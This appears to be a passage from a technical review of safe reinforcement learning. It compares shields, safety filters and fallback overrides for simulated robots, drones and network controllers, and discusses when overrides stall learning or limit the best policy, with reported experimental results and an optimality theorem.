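The new objective also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose attempts succeed with a fixed probability s, and the policy controls only how often it makes an attempt. If s is below c, the best policy under GracefulRL makes an attempt (1 − c)/(1 − s) of the time. At s = 0.2 and c = 0.4, that is 75%, for an average reward of 0.25, whereas always falling back would earn 0.4. The policy earns less in the short term but keeps practising, which helps if practice raises s.

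In SafeMaze, GracefulRL achieved more successes with fewer errors than two alternatives, including the "delightful" weighting that Mei and Osband analysed. GracefulRL also worked on language models. On AIME mathematics competition problems, a model with 4 billion parameters made errors 8.9% of the time when prompted to be careful, compared with 79.1% when prompted always to answer, and its success rate was only about 3 percentage points lower. In the game Minesweeper with c = 0.5, RLOO collapsed to the fallback, while GracefulRL won 77.4% of games. Training with no reward for falling back led to wins in 67.4% of games.

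GracefulRL still needs some successes to learn from. In SafeMaze with c = 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 attempts per update collapsed to the fallback, while runs with 64 kept solving some mazes.

In all these tasks the policy chooses the fallback itself, so nothing replaces a failed attempt, which earns 0. If an outside override caught every failing attempt and delivered the fallback's reward instead, an attempt would earn s + (1 − s)c on average, which is more than c whenever s is above zero. Training would then no longer favour the fallback. SafeMaze therefore tests only the harmful case from the previous section. Under an outside override, that case arises when the accepted actions are worse on average than the fallback.

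### Short episodes and distorted costs

A shield can also leave a policy short of time to finish its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shielding on several small grid tasks in which the agent has incomplete information about its situation. In one task, Refuel, a rover has to reach the opposite corner without hitting an obstacle or emptying its battery. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge before it strays too far from a charging station, so it may need several attempts to get across.

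With very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while the unshielded rover risked running out of fuel and often arrived in under 13 steps. The difference faded with longer episodes. The shielded rover failed because it ran out of time, not because its proposals were rejected, since this shield acts before the policy chooses. A shielded expert might have run out of time too, in which case the rule was too strict for the episode length. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, so a rover that never arrives also has no reward to learn from.

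*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proposed making the safety critic overestimate the probability of failure in order to restrict exploration. In *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue that this can inflate or flatten the predicted costs. If the critic rates every nearby action as about equally dangerous, its slope gives the policy little indication of which direction is safer, and improvement can stall.

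In CarGoal2, where a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards, the mean squared error in the slope of the predicted costs was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. It was 0.10 for the researchers' own version, which is most cautious about actions that are both uncertain and costly.

However, the rewards do not show a stall. In the same task, the policy with the conservative critic earned 8.65, compared with 7.54 for the ordinary safety critic and 8.74 for an agent with no safety critic. The distorted slope evidently did not prevent learning in CarGoal2. The conservative critic also led to higher rewards than the ordinary one in four of the six tasks. These experiments penalised predicted costs during training instead of replacing actions, so they are only indirect evidence about overrides.

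### Overrides that speed learning up

Some of the best evidence against stalling also predates 2025. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) trained agents on slippery grids with pits. The reward was +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling into a pit, which ended the episode, and −0.5 for each step. The agents used Q-learning with a table of estimated action values. The shield at first permitted every action. After every 1,000 episodes, the researchers built a new shield from a model of the dangers the agent had met so far.

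In the zigzag grids, a straight walk to the goal crosses slippery tiles next to pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest of the eight grids. In the fourth, shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as many. In the two largest, unshielded agents still could not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. The shielded agents did better on average, though their results varied widely. In the largest of a separate set of grids with walls, shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still did not after 30,000.

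The likely reason is that a fall ends the episode before the agent can find the reward. An exploring agent with a 5% chance of falling at each step would survive a 20-step route 36% of the time, but a 60-step route only 5% of the time. A shield that prevents most falls therefore helps more on longer routes. In a third set of grids, where the pits lay farther from the best path, Tappler and colleagues found hardly any difference at any size.

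Carr and colleagues saw the same effect in a maze of traps called Obstacle. Acting at random, an unshielded agent lasted about 12 steps before crashing. A shielded agent could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. In Evade, where an agent has to escape from a faster robot, the shield raised a random policy's chance of reaching the exit from about 1% to 8%, but it barely improved learning because it seldom had to restrict the agent's choices.

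Newer work also finds speed-ups. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report that in a grid task with an adversary, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and the unshielded agent failed. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shielded methods needed less data to reach the same performance and generally converged faster. But the methods in the second paper learn from a fixed dataset, so the shield could not reduce the experience available to them. That reduction causes gridlock, so the paper tests only whether ruling out dangerous actions helps.

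*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a shielded version of PPO converged slightly slower than plain PPO in most tasks and much slower in two called Bridge Crossing, but still converged within 100,000 steps. Bridge Crossing was harder for the shielded agent because it had to discover a longer, safer path, whereas plain PPO ignored the danger and could learn to walk straight towards the goal.

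### What separates the two groups

The shields in the zigzag grids, Obstacle and Refuel all restrict the policy's options in advance, so the acceptance rate is 1 from the start. Their speed-ups therefore cannot show what happens when an override rejects most proposals. The CartPole and drone experiments started with a low acceptance rate, and their policies still improved. But these were easier tests than training a neural network with an on-policy algorithm, because CartPole and the simulated drone used an off-policy algorithm and the real drone had a simple controller to tune.

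Episode length can favour training with or without an override, because the override gives the policy more time by preventing crashes but uses up time with detours and waiting. The shielded agent in Obstacle needed about 47 steps to find the exit and had 100 available. With a limit of 30, it would have found the exit much less often. In Refuel, the detours used up the time in short episodes and mattered less in long ones. The Refuel result is firmer evidence than a comparison between studies, because Carr and colleagues varied the episode length within the same task.

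The position of the reward also matters. In the zigzag grids, the goal lies beyond the pits, and the shield prevents accidents on the way without blocking the route. In CartPole, some targets lie in the region where the fallback takes over, so the override blocks the behaviour that would earn the reward.

Whether the fallback makes progress on the task also matters. A fallback that brakes keeps the system safe but uses up time, as do the rover's trips back to the charger. In the software that Pranger and Könighofer describe, the user can choose either a fixed braking action or the safe action with the highest estimated value as the replacement. The second option may make progress on the task, but the value estimates are poor early in training. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of fallback with everything else held equal.

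A fallback also has to work from the states in which it takes over. In a simulated walking task, Daneshmand and colleagues measured the share of failing states from which a recovery controller could rescue the robot. This share predicted how training under the controller would turn out, but the controller's score from its own training did not.

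## Does an override limit the best policy that can be learned?

Critics of overrides often treat two different claims as one. The first is that an override lowers the best return any policy can reach. If that is true, more training cannot help, and an engineer has to change the override. The second is that the best policy is still available under the override but hard to find. If that is true, the learning method or the starting policy has to change.

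*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* disputes the first claim and cites four earlier works as examples of it, but at least two of them are about the second. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, consider a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a drone has learned that flying straight ahead is best, but a tower is in the way. The nearest safe heading is 20 degrees to the left, into a courtyard, for a return of 30. A heading 30 degrees to the right leads to an open street and a return of 80, but the filter picks the left heading because it is closer to straight ahead. For learners that estimate action values, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the highest estimate instead of correcting an unsafe choice afterwards.

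Some shields reject unsafe actions and make the policy sample again until one passes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) argue that training with such a shield can end in a suboptimal policy even if the shield identifies safe actions perfectly, because the algorithm updates the policy as though the accepted action had come straight from it. A better policy exists under the same override, but the learner misses it because its updates don't account for the override.

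### The optimality theorem

The theorem compares two versions of the same task, each a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of states, actions and rewards. In the *safety-critical* version, the policy acts directly and must avoid failure states with probability 1, so a policy that crashes on one flight in a million does not qualify.

In some states, such as that of the speeding car two feet from a wall, failure has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. The definition therefore uses Ω, the largest set of non-failure states that the system can stay within forever by taking the right actions. An action is safe in a state of Ω if every state it could lead to is also in Ω.

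In the *filtered* version, the policy may propose anything, and a filter φ turns proposal a in state s into the executed action φ(s, a). The filter is part of the environment, so the learner sees only the reward and the next state that the executed action produces. A *perfect* filter has two properties:

1. φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
2. If a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

The second property makes the filter *least restrictive*, because it intervenes only when the proposal could take the system out of Ω.

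With a perfect filter, training never causes a failure, and an algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges in the filtered process. The third part of the theorem answers the first claim by showing that the best policy in the filtered process, run through the same filter, does as well as the best safe policy in the original.

The proof of this part compares the equations for the optimal value V(s), the best return achievable from state s:

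filtered: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

safety-critical: V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here r is the reward and E[V(s′)] is the average optimal value of the next state. In the one-decision example from earlier, the safe actions yield 10 (the careful turn), 4 (the detour) and 5 (hovering). In the filtered version, the unsafe dash turns into hovering, so the four proposals yield 10, 4, 5 and 5, and the maximum is still 10.

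The same holds in general because a perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones, which makes the two equations identical. Since γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal values agree in every state of Ω.

Finally, any policy run through the filter gets the same return in both versions. If its return is within ε of the filtered optimum, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

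The proof does not depend on which safe action the filter substitutes. If the filter replaced the dash with the detour instead of hovering, the maximum would still be 10. The quality of this fallback action can greatly affect how fast a policy learns, but under a perfect filter it does not affect the best policy that can be learned.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) provides a precedent for the convergence part by combining the shield and environment into a single decision process. A shield that makes the policy sample again violates the condition that corrections stay constant over time, because the replacement actions change whenever the policy does.

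### When the filter is too strict

Much of the answer depends on the second property. Suppose the drone can reach a customer by three routes. A delivery adds 100 to the return, each second subtracts 1, and a crash makes the total return −100, with no discounting.

| Route | Time | Chance of a crash | Expected return | Perfect filter | Over-strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under a crane | 10 s | 1% | 88.1 | Blocks | Blocks |
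| Narrow street | 20 s | 0 | 80 | Allows | Blocks |
| Ring road | 60 s | 0 | 40 | Allows | Allows |

The perfect filter lowers the drone's return by 8.1 compared with an unrestricted policy, but any policy that never crashes would lose that much. The over-strict filter lowers it by another 40. In the proof, the maximum under this filter is taken over fewer actions than the safety-critical maximum, so the equations no longer match. A policy trained under this filter can learn the ring road perfectly and reach an acceptance rate of 1, so the loss would not show up as a stall or as frequent interventions.

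Latching overrides and rules that depend only on the state lack the second property, because both can replace safe proposals. They may still leave the best safe policy intact, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

A shield can also be too strict because its model of the environment is too coarse. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that their shields interfere as little as possible given such a model. In their water-tank example, the tank must stay below 100 litres, and an open valve must stay open for three seconds. The model allows for an inflow of up to 2 litres per second, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would also be safe.

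More data can reduce this kind of strictness. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields built from few samples led to suboptimal rewards because they had to allow for the worst case. With more samples, rewards came close to those under a shield built with exact knowledge of the environment.

An override can block many safe actions without lowering the optimum. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the optimum stays the same if the shield still allows the best safe behaviour, and that a stricter shield can even make useful coordination easier to learn. In the drone example, a filter that blocked only the ring road would leave the optimum at 80 and give the policy one fewer poor route to try.

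### Safety as a probability

Requiring zero risk also means that engineers have to assume a limit on wind strength. If gusts of any strength were possible, however unlikely, no flight would be safe with probability 1 and Ω would be empty. The guarantee therefore holds only while the wind stays within that limit.

Allowing a small risk creates a different problem. Suppose the drone may crash on at most 1.5% of flights, and the wind sends it east or west with equal probability. Each side has a shortcut with a 2% chance of a crash. Taking the shortcut only in the east gives an overall risk of 1%, which is within the limit, but taking it on both sides gives 2%. When the drone is in the east and proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information from that flight about what the policy would have done in the west. Permitting the shortcut therefore lets some policies exceed the limit, while blocking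 it rules out policies that would have stayed within it.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that with such a threshold, no shield can provide the strong guarantees of both safety and permissiveness. It offers an optimistic and a pessimistic shield, each with one strong guarantee and a weaker version of the other.

*ProSh* (2025) calculates what an inaccurate safety critic costs when the limit is a budget d on expected discounted safety costs. If the critic's error is at most Δ, an allowance of d + 2Δ is enough to match the best policy within the original budget. The guaranteed limit on the actual cost then rises to

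d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ_c)

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With d = 0.1, Δ = 0.01 and γ_c = 0.99, the allowance is 0.12 but the guaranteed limit is 1.12. The actual cost may be far lower, but the guarantee has become about eleven times weaker than the original budget.

### Tests with a simulated car

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests the theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In Goal, a car drives to a target among four pillars inside a square wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing the wall.

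The policy was trained with SAC under one of two filters, both of which relied on a fallback trained beforehand. The value-based filter uses a learned estimate of safety. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action if the car can come to a safe stop.

The researchers compared these with SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps average violations within a budget. They ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. The rollout-based filter had no violations during training, and the value-based filter had fewer than either baseline. Final returns under both filters matched or exceeded those of the baselines. In Circle, the policy under the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and ended with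 a clearly higher return, probably because driving fast often takes an unfiltered car into the wall.

These results fit the theorem but do not test it closely. The best safe return in these tasks is unknown, and unfiltered SAC evidently did not reach it in Circle. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so the result applies to a filter whose strictness was tuned to the task.

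### A game between robots

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to a contest between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If both robots have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe policies, meaning that neither robot can gain by switching to another safe policy. The argument is much the same as before. A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so any safe improvement would also have been available in the filtered game.

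The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained players through this filter with a version of PPO and kept it in place for the matches. Four baselines learned safety and the task together, without a filter. Each baseline played both as trained and with the same filter added only at deployment. The robots played the symmetric game and another in which an attacker had to reach a line before time ran out.

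| Training method | Symmetric game, no filter in matches | Symmetric game, with filter | Attack and defence, no filter in matches | Attack and defence, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
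| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter at deployment raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points but had little effect on average win rates against the other methods. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four baselines. These policies kept proposing unsafe moves in some states, so the filter interrupted them often. The policy trained through the same filter won most often in both games, so the filter did not prevent strong play.

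The matches did not meet the theorem's conditions, because the robot trained through the filter still broke a safety rule in about 10% of symmetric games and some opponents played without a filter. In ten trials per role against a human, this robot scored in seven as attacker and held out until time ran out in seven as defender. The best baseline succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender, but ten trials per role are too few to show that the difference is real. The CPO robot committed no violations in its ten trials as defender, but the human scored in all of them.

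### A filter that only approximates the perfect one

One of the tasks in *FAITH* allows a closer check because its best safe return is known. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and has to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward is highest 2 units from the centre, so the best safe policy moves the point as close to the 1-unit limit as it can and brakes just in time.

| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
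|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO through a filter built from the exact safety limits | −219.40 | 100% |
| *FAITH*, with a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| *FAITH*, policy not trained through the filter | −230.45 | 97.52% |
| PPO through a simplified filter, strict setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO through a simplified filter, lax setting | −187.46 | 0% |

When the filter used the exact limits, PPO came within 0.03 of the optimum, which is consistent with the theorem. The strict setting of the simplified filter, which ignores the limit on acceleration, reduced the return by about 22. The lax setting gave a higher return than the optimal safe controller, but only because the safety rule was broken in every episode. A high return under a filter is therefore a good result only if the safety record is also good.

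The researchers acknowledge that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to the finished controller. The theorem also assumes a fixed filter, whereas theirs changed during training, but this seems to have made little difference to the return. When they froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through it, the return was −221.09, almost the same as before.

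On a version of the Circle task, *FAITH* had a return of 19.20 with no violations. Without training through the filter, the return fell to 8.96 and 1.56% of episodes were unsafe. In the largest test, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. The filter raised the share of safe episodes from 80.37% to 99.95%, and the robot kept 97% of the unfiltered return. Since the best safe return is unknown, the 3% loss could be unavoidable for any safe policy, or it could be the result of an imperfect filter.

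In a harder version, each episode began with a push to the robot. The share of safe episodes rose from 21.53% to 85.45%, but the return fell from 123.2 to 80.0, partly because the robot learned to fall away from the protected area. A hard enough push may make a violation unavoidable, and the theorem does not apply to such an episode because it starts outside Ω.

### Why gridlock is still possible

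A policy in gridlock is consistent with the theorem. In the one-decision example, the best return under a perfect filter is 10, but a policy that proposes the dash 98% of the time earns 5.04. By the theorem, its shortfall of 4.96 is the same in deployment. The theorem doesn't bound how long training takes to close this gap, which depends on the starting policy because the gradient contains the factor p.

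The convergence result in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* is also conditional. The algorithm must already have a convergence guarantee, and the conditions for that guarantee, such as suitable step sizes and sufficient coverage of states and actions, must still hold under the filter. The paper leaves the rate of convergence to future work. *RECREG* (2026) proves a related result for Q-learning under a shield that changes over time, but it too requires the agent to visit every state and action infinitely often. Li and colleagues showed for softmax policies that an algorithm guaranteed to converge can still take impractically long to do so. Neural networks trained with PPO or SAC have no general guarantee of reaching the optimum.

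Coverage can fail completely if the policy does not explore. Suppose the filter caps the drone's speed towards a wall at 1 metre per second, the best speed is 0.5, and the policy always proposes 3. Because of action aliasing, an accurate critic has zero slope at 3, so the policy keeps proposing 3 even though the filter would accept 0.5.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, showed this with a simulated four-rotor drone. They trained a critic for a single state and then updated a deterministic policy 50 times. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. When the filter was part of the environment, the policy's proposals never became safe, and the corrected actions did not reach the best action either. Markgraf and colleagues add that an inaccurate critic can reduce the problem, since its errors may create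 a slope where the true values are flat.

The update rule can also determine whether the agent finds the best policy. Alshiekh and colleagues trained several Q-learning agents under the same shield in a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. Only one way of updating the agent after a correction led to the best path, while the other shielded agents settled on worse ones.

The robot game and *FAITH* are more relevant to gridlock than the experiments with SAC because both trained neural networks with on-policy methods. Both also made the start of training easier. *FAITH*'s filter begins by leaving actions almost unchanged and puts more weight on safety as training proceeds. The robot game used a finished filter from the beginning, but that filter switched to the fallback only when it could not correct the proposed action. The robots also received a separate reward for walking, at full strength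 for the first 1,000 of 5,000 iterations, so they could improve long before they scored a touchdown.

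## What can a policy learn from the steps on which it was overridden?

When an override rejects most proposals, most of the data comes from overridden steps. A method that could learn from these steps would make a low acceptance rate much less harmful. Learning from them is difficult because each has two actions, the proposed one and the executed one, but only one outcome. The learning algorithm can credit the outcome to the proposed action, credit it to the executed action, or discard the step.

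### One step, three labels

Suppose the drone is close to a wall, and its policy proposes a dash with probability 0.9, a careful turn with probability 0.099 and hovering with probability 0.001. It proposes the dash, but the override makes it hover instead. The reward is −1 for the lost second and the critic values the next state at 50, so without discounting the step is worth 49. The critic had predicted 47, so the outcome is 2 better than expected.

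| Credit goes to | On-policy update | Off-policy update |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Makes the dash more probable | Moves the estimated value of the dash towards 49 |
| Executed action | Makes hovering more probable | Moves the estimated value of hovering towards 49 |
| Neither | No change | No change |

For an off-policy learner, both labels are correct. Hovering here is worth 49 with or without the override, while proposing the dash is worth 49 only while the override is in place. But the executed label gives the critic no information about the dash, so the critic has to extrapolate. This can lead to the overestimated values that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tried to prevent with extra critics.

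For an on-policy learner, it is a mistake to label an overridden step with the executed action, because the policy gradient assumes that the policy chose the actions in the data. This policy would hover once in 1,000 visits to the state, but the override makes the drone hover on about 90% of them, so hovering appears in the update about 900 times as often as it should.

Whether an on-policy learner should credit the proposed action depends on what triggers the override. If the override responds to the action, proposing the dash caused the hovering, and crediting the dash gives the ordinary policy gradient for an environment that includes the override. If the override responds only to the state, the drone would have hovered whatever the policy proposed. Crediting the proposal then adds noise to the gradient but no bias. The probabilities always sum to 1, so ∇log π(a | s) averages to zero over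 the policy's own proposals, and so does its product with an outcome that doesn't depend on the proposal.

Discarding the step removes that noise, so it is the better choice under a state-based rule. Under an action-based rule, it can also remove useful information. In the earlier one-decision example, the careful turn earns 10, the detour 4 and the fallback 5, and the policy proposes the turn and the detour 1% of the time each. If the critic also learns only from accepted steps, it predicts 7, so the turn looks 3 better than expected and the detour 3 worse. The policy learns to prefer the turn to the detour, but the two effects on the dash cancel, so the policy does not move away from it. It should move away, because the turn earns 5 more than the fallback and the detour only 1 less. A critic trained on every step predicts 5.04, which almost removes the error.

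### Why reweighting fails

Importance weighting is a standard way to learn from actions that the policy didn't choose. It multiplies a step's contribution by the probability that the policy would have chosen the executed action, divided by the probability that the fallback would have. In the example, the fallback always hovers and the policy hovers with probability 0.001, so the weight is 0.001 and the step contributes almost nothing. If a method multiplies the weights along a sequence, ten such steps have a combined weight of 10⁻³⁰.

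A fallback that acts at random can cause the opposite problem. Suppose it hovers 99.9% of the time and makes the careful turn 0.1% of the time, while the policy would make the turn 90% of the time. Among 1,000 overridden steps, about one is a turn, with a weight of 900. The others have a combined weight of at most about 100, so the estimate depends mostly on one step.

The importance weight is undefined when actions are continuous and the fallback is deterministic. The policy spreads its probability over a range of velocities, but the fallback puts all of its probability on one exact value, so the fallback has no probability density to divide by. Many fallbacks are deterministic, including any that simply brakes.

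Daneshmand and colleagues identify another problem with reweighting under state-based overrides. Overridden steps then add nothing to the gradient of the return that the policy and fallback earn together. Reweighting generally gives these steps a nonzero contribution, so its gradient estimate is biased as well as noisy.

Reweighting data that includes overridden steps was tested on three simulated robots whose recovery controllers acted at random. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, a batch of weighted steps was never worth more than an equally weighted batch 0.5% of its size. The variance of the reweighted gradient was up to 8 × 10¹² times that of the gradient computed without the overridden steps. Capping the weights at 10 made training possible, but on the four-legged Ant the final reward was 793, compared with 1,325 when the algorithm dropped the overridden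 steps. The difference was 7% on Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot, and within the noise on HalfCheetah.

### Keeping overridden steps for the critic

Wigmore and colleagues' queueing method drops overridden steps from the policy update but trains the critic on every step, because some of the cost the critic must predict arises while the fallback is choosing the actions.

They tested the method on four simulated networks, where the aim was to keep the total number of waiting packets low. In two of them, users shared a base station and the controller activated one link at a time. The fallback there was MaxWeight, which activates the link with the largest product of queue length and capacity. In the other two, packets travelled through intermediate nodes, and the fallback was Backpressure, a related rule that routes packets away from congestion. They first ran the fallback alone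 to estimate a threshold, the number of waiting packets above which it reliably shrinks the queues. In a network with four users, the estimate was 22. The neural network then acted below the threshold and the fallback above it.

The simulation never reset, because an operator can't empty a live network's queues to restart training. Without a fallback, an average-cost version of PPO kept the queues stable in only one of the four networks, where even random decisions would have done so. In the other three, the queues grew without limit. With the fallback, the PPO-based method had a lower average backlog than MaxWeight or Backpressure in all four networks. Its recent average fell below theirs after about 100,000 steps in the two easier networks and about 300,000 in the two harder ones.

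Here, a neural network trained on-policy from scratch under an override and did not stall. The paper gives no acceptance rates, however, so the policy may have controlled a large share of the steps from the start. It also includes no comparison with a version that kept overridden steps in the policy update, so the results show that discarding those steps can work, but not that it is the best choice.

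### SafeExplorer

SafeExplorer, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, also takes its policy gradient from accepted steps alone. With N accepted steps in a batch, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ Âₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over the accepted steps

Here Âₜ is the estimated advantage of the action at step t, calculated from the whole trajectory, including the steps under the fallback. The delay an intervention causes therefore lowers Âₜ for the accepted steps that led to it.

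The proof that this gradient is unbiased covers only state-based overrides, so it excludes shields that check the proposed action. PPO's approximations also make the practical update differ slightly from the exact gradient.

SafeExplorer uses the overridden steps in two other ways. One is to calculate the critic's target directly. Training gives no reward during a recovery, so if the robot and fallback are both deterministic and the recovery succeeds after k steps, the value of the state where it began is

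V(sₜ) = γᵏ V(sₜ₊ₖ)

The critic doesn't have to estimate the value of any state in between. The formula also discounts the later value more when the recovery is longer. With γ = 0.99, a 5-step recovery keeps 95% of that value and a 20-step recovery keeps 82%. On Ant, where recoveries averaged 159 steps, a recovery of that length keeps only 20%. This discounting acts as a penalty for being overridden, and no one has to choose its size.

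The other use of overridden steps is imitation. An extra term in the training objective raises the probability of the fallback's actions, but only if the recovery succeeded. This is a form of executed-action labelling that doesn't treat the action as the policy's choice. It gives the policy an example of what to do in a state where the policy gradient is zero.

#### Falls avoided

The researchers trained each method ten times per robot, for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1. The fallbacks were neural networks trained beforehand to stand and stabilise the robot, and the robots also fell during that training.

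| Robot | Falls with PPO, no fallback | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Falls while training the fallback | Reduction if these count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 168 | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 17,723 | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 5,469 | 2.8-fold |

SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's final reward on all three robots. The larger reductions apply if a safe fallback already exists or if many training runs share it. Even without a fallback, CPO fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, but it earned much less reward on Ant (1,153 compared with 2,698).

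The Ant policy no longer needed its fallback by the end of training. On Go1, the fallback still acted on about 5% of steps. In a separate set of Go1 runs, switching it off lowered the return from 5,384 to 4,800.

#### What the overridden steps contributed

Daneshmand and colleagues also added the parts of SafeExplorer one at a time. Each cell gives the final reward, followed by the number of falls.

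| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden steps kept in the policy update | 4,884 / 165 | 1,364 / 4,505 | 6,004 / 2,844 |
| Overridden steps dropped | 1,982 / 306 | 222 / 50,011 | 4,374 / 972 |
| Dropped, with calculated critic targets | 3,870 / 73 | 174 / 35,481 | 4,473 / 926 |
| Full SafeExplorer, with imitation | 3,855 / 15 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

Dropping the overridden steps lowered the reward on all three robots, even though it is the correct choice in theory. This doesn't show that the biased gradient is better, because the version that dropped the steps from the policy update also dropped them from the critic's training, unlike the queueing method.

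The version that kept the overridden steps may have learned almost nothing from most of them. It stored the fallback's action with the probability that the policy had assigned to its own proposed action. PPO scales each step by the current probability of the stored action divided by the stored probability. Since the policy hardly ever chooses the fallback's action, this ratio was close to zero, and those steps barely changed the policy.

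Training collapsed when the researchers instead stored the fallback's action with its true probability under the policy. To see why, suppose the policy's proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the fallback's action is 1, and an update moves the mean to 0.05. The ratio of new to old probability is then 1.45 for a typical proposal of 0.1, but 131 for the fallback's action. PPO limits the effect of large ratios when the outcome was better than expected, but not when it was worse. On Go1, two versions with this flaw fell 82 and 164 times as often as the same versions without the overridden steps.

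Imitation made the largest difference on Ant, where about 9% of recoveries ended in a fall. Without imitation, the fallback stayed in control for nearly all of training, which looks like gridlock. The full method reached an intervention rate of almost zero under the same rule, so a more skilled policy was able to escape the fallback. But PPO without an override also failed on Ant, with a reward of 259, so the override may not be what prevented learning.

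#### A fallback that destroyed learning

A stronger case comes from Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that falls quickly once it loses balance. Daneshmand and colleagues changed only the fallback, keeping the override rule and the algorithm the same. A fallback's catch rate is the share of failing states from which it could rescue the robot.

| Fallback | Falls in training | Reward in training |
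|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| Catch rate 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Catch rate 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Catch rate 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The two weak fallbacks caused about three times as many falls as using no fallback, and the policy learned almost nothing. Over 8 million training steps, 120,080 falls amount to one every 67 steps, compared with one every 211 for PPO alone. The policy therefore had much shorter episodes to learn from, and the fallback controlled part of each one.

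Here the walker did learn from the same amount of experience without an override, so this result meets the criterion for gridlock that the Ant result does not. The researchers did not run the other test, which is to check whether a skilled walker triggers fewer interventions under the same rule. The fallback itself was also making the walker fall, so a missing gradient isn't the only cause. Dropping overridden steps can't correct for that, because the short episodes and frequent falls remain in the data.

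Even the policy trained with the best fallback scored only 260 when the researchers switched the fallback off, compared with 861 for PPO. It fell less often during training but did not learn to walk well on its own.

### Simulating the rejected action

An algorithm can learn more from an overridden step if it can find out what the proposed action would have done. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues does this with a simulator. While the fallback controls the real system, the neural network keeps proposing actions, and the simulator calculates the next state and reward for each one without carrying it out on the real system. If the action would have taken the system to a state from which the fallback could not guarantee safety, the reward is a large penalty.

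Simulating the proposed action gives the algorithm a predicted outcome for that action, which removes the labelling problem. Some overrides already simulate one step ahead to judge a proposal, so they need little extra calculation. The algorithm also keeps getting data when a fallback stays in control for a long time. However, the simulator must be accurate, and it looks only one step ahead from states the system actually visits.

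In one experiment, a rover had to reach a target in a field of obstacles. Its neural network had already trained for 5 million steps. Phan and colleagues then ran it from 10,000 starting points, and the fallback took over in 456 of those runs, for 70,974 steps in total. The network was updated once on each of these steps. Before and after these updates, they tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points.

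| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 70,974 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an action that would trigger the fallback | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

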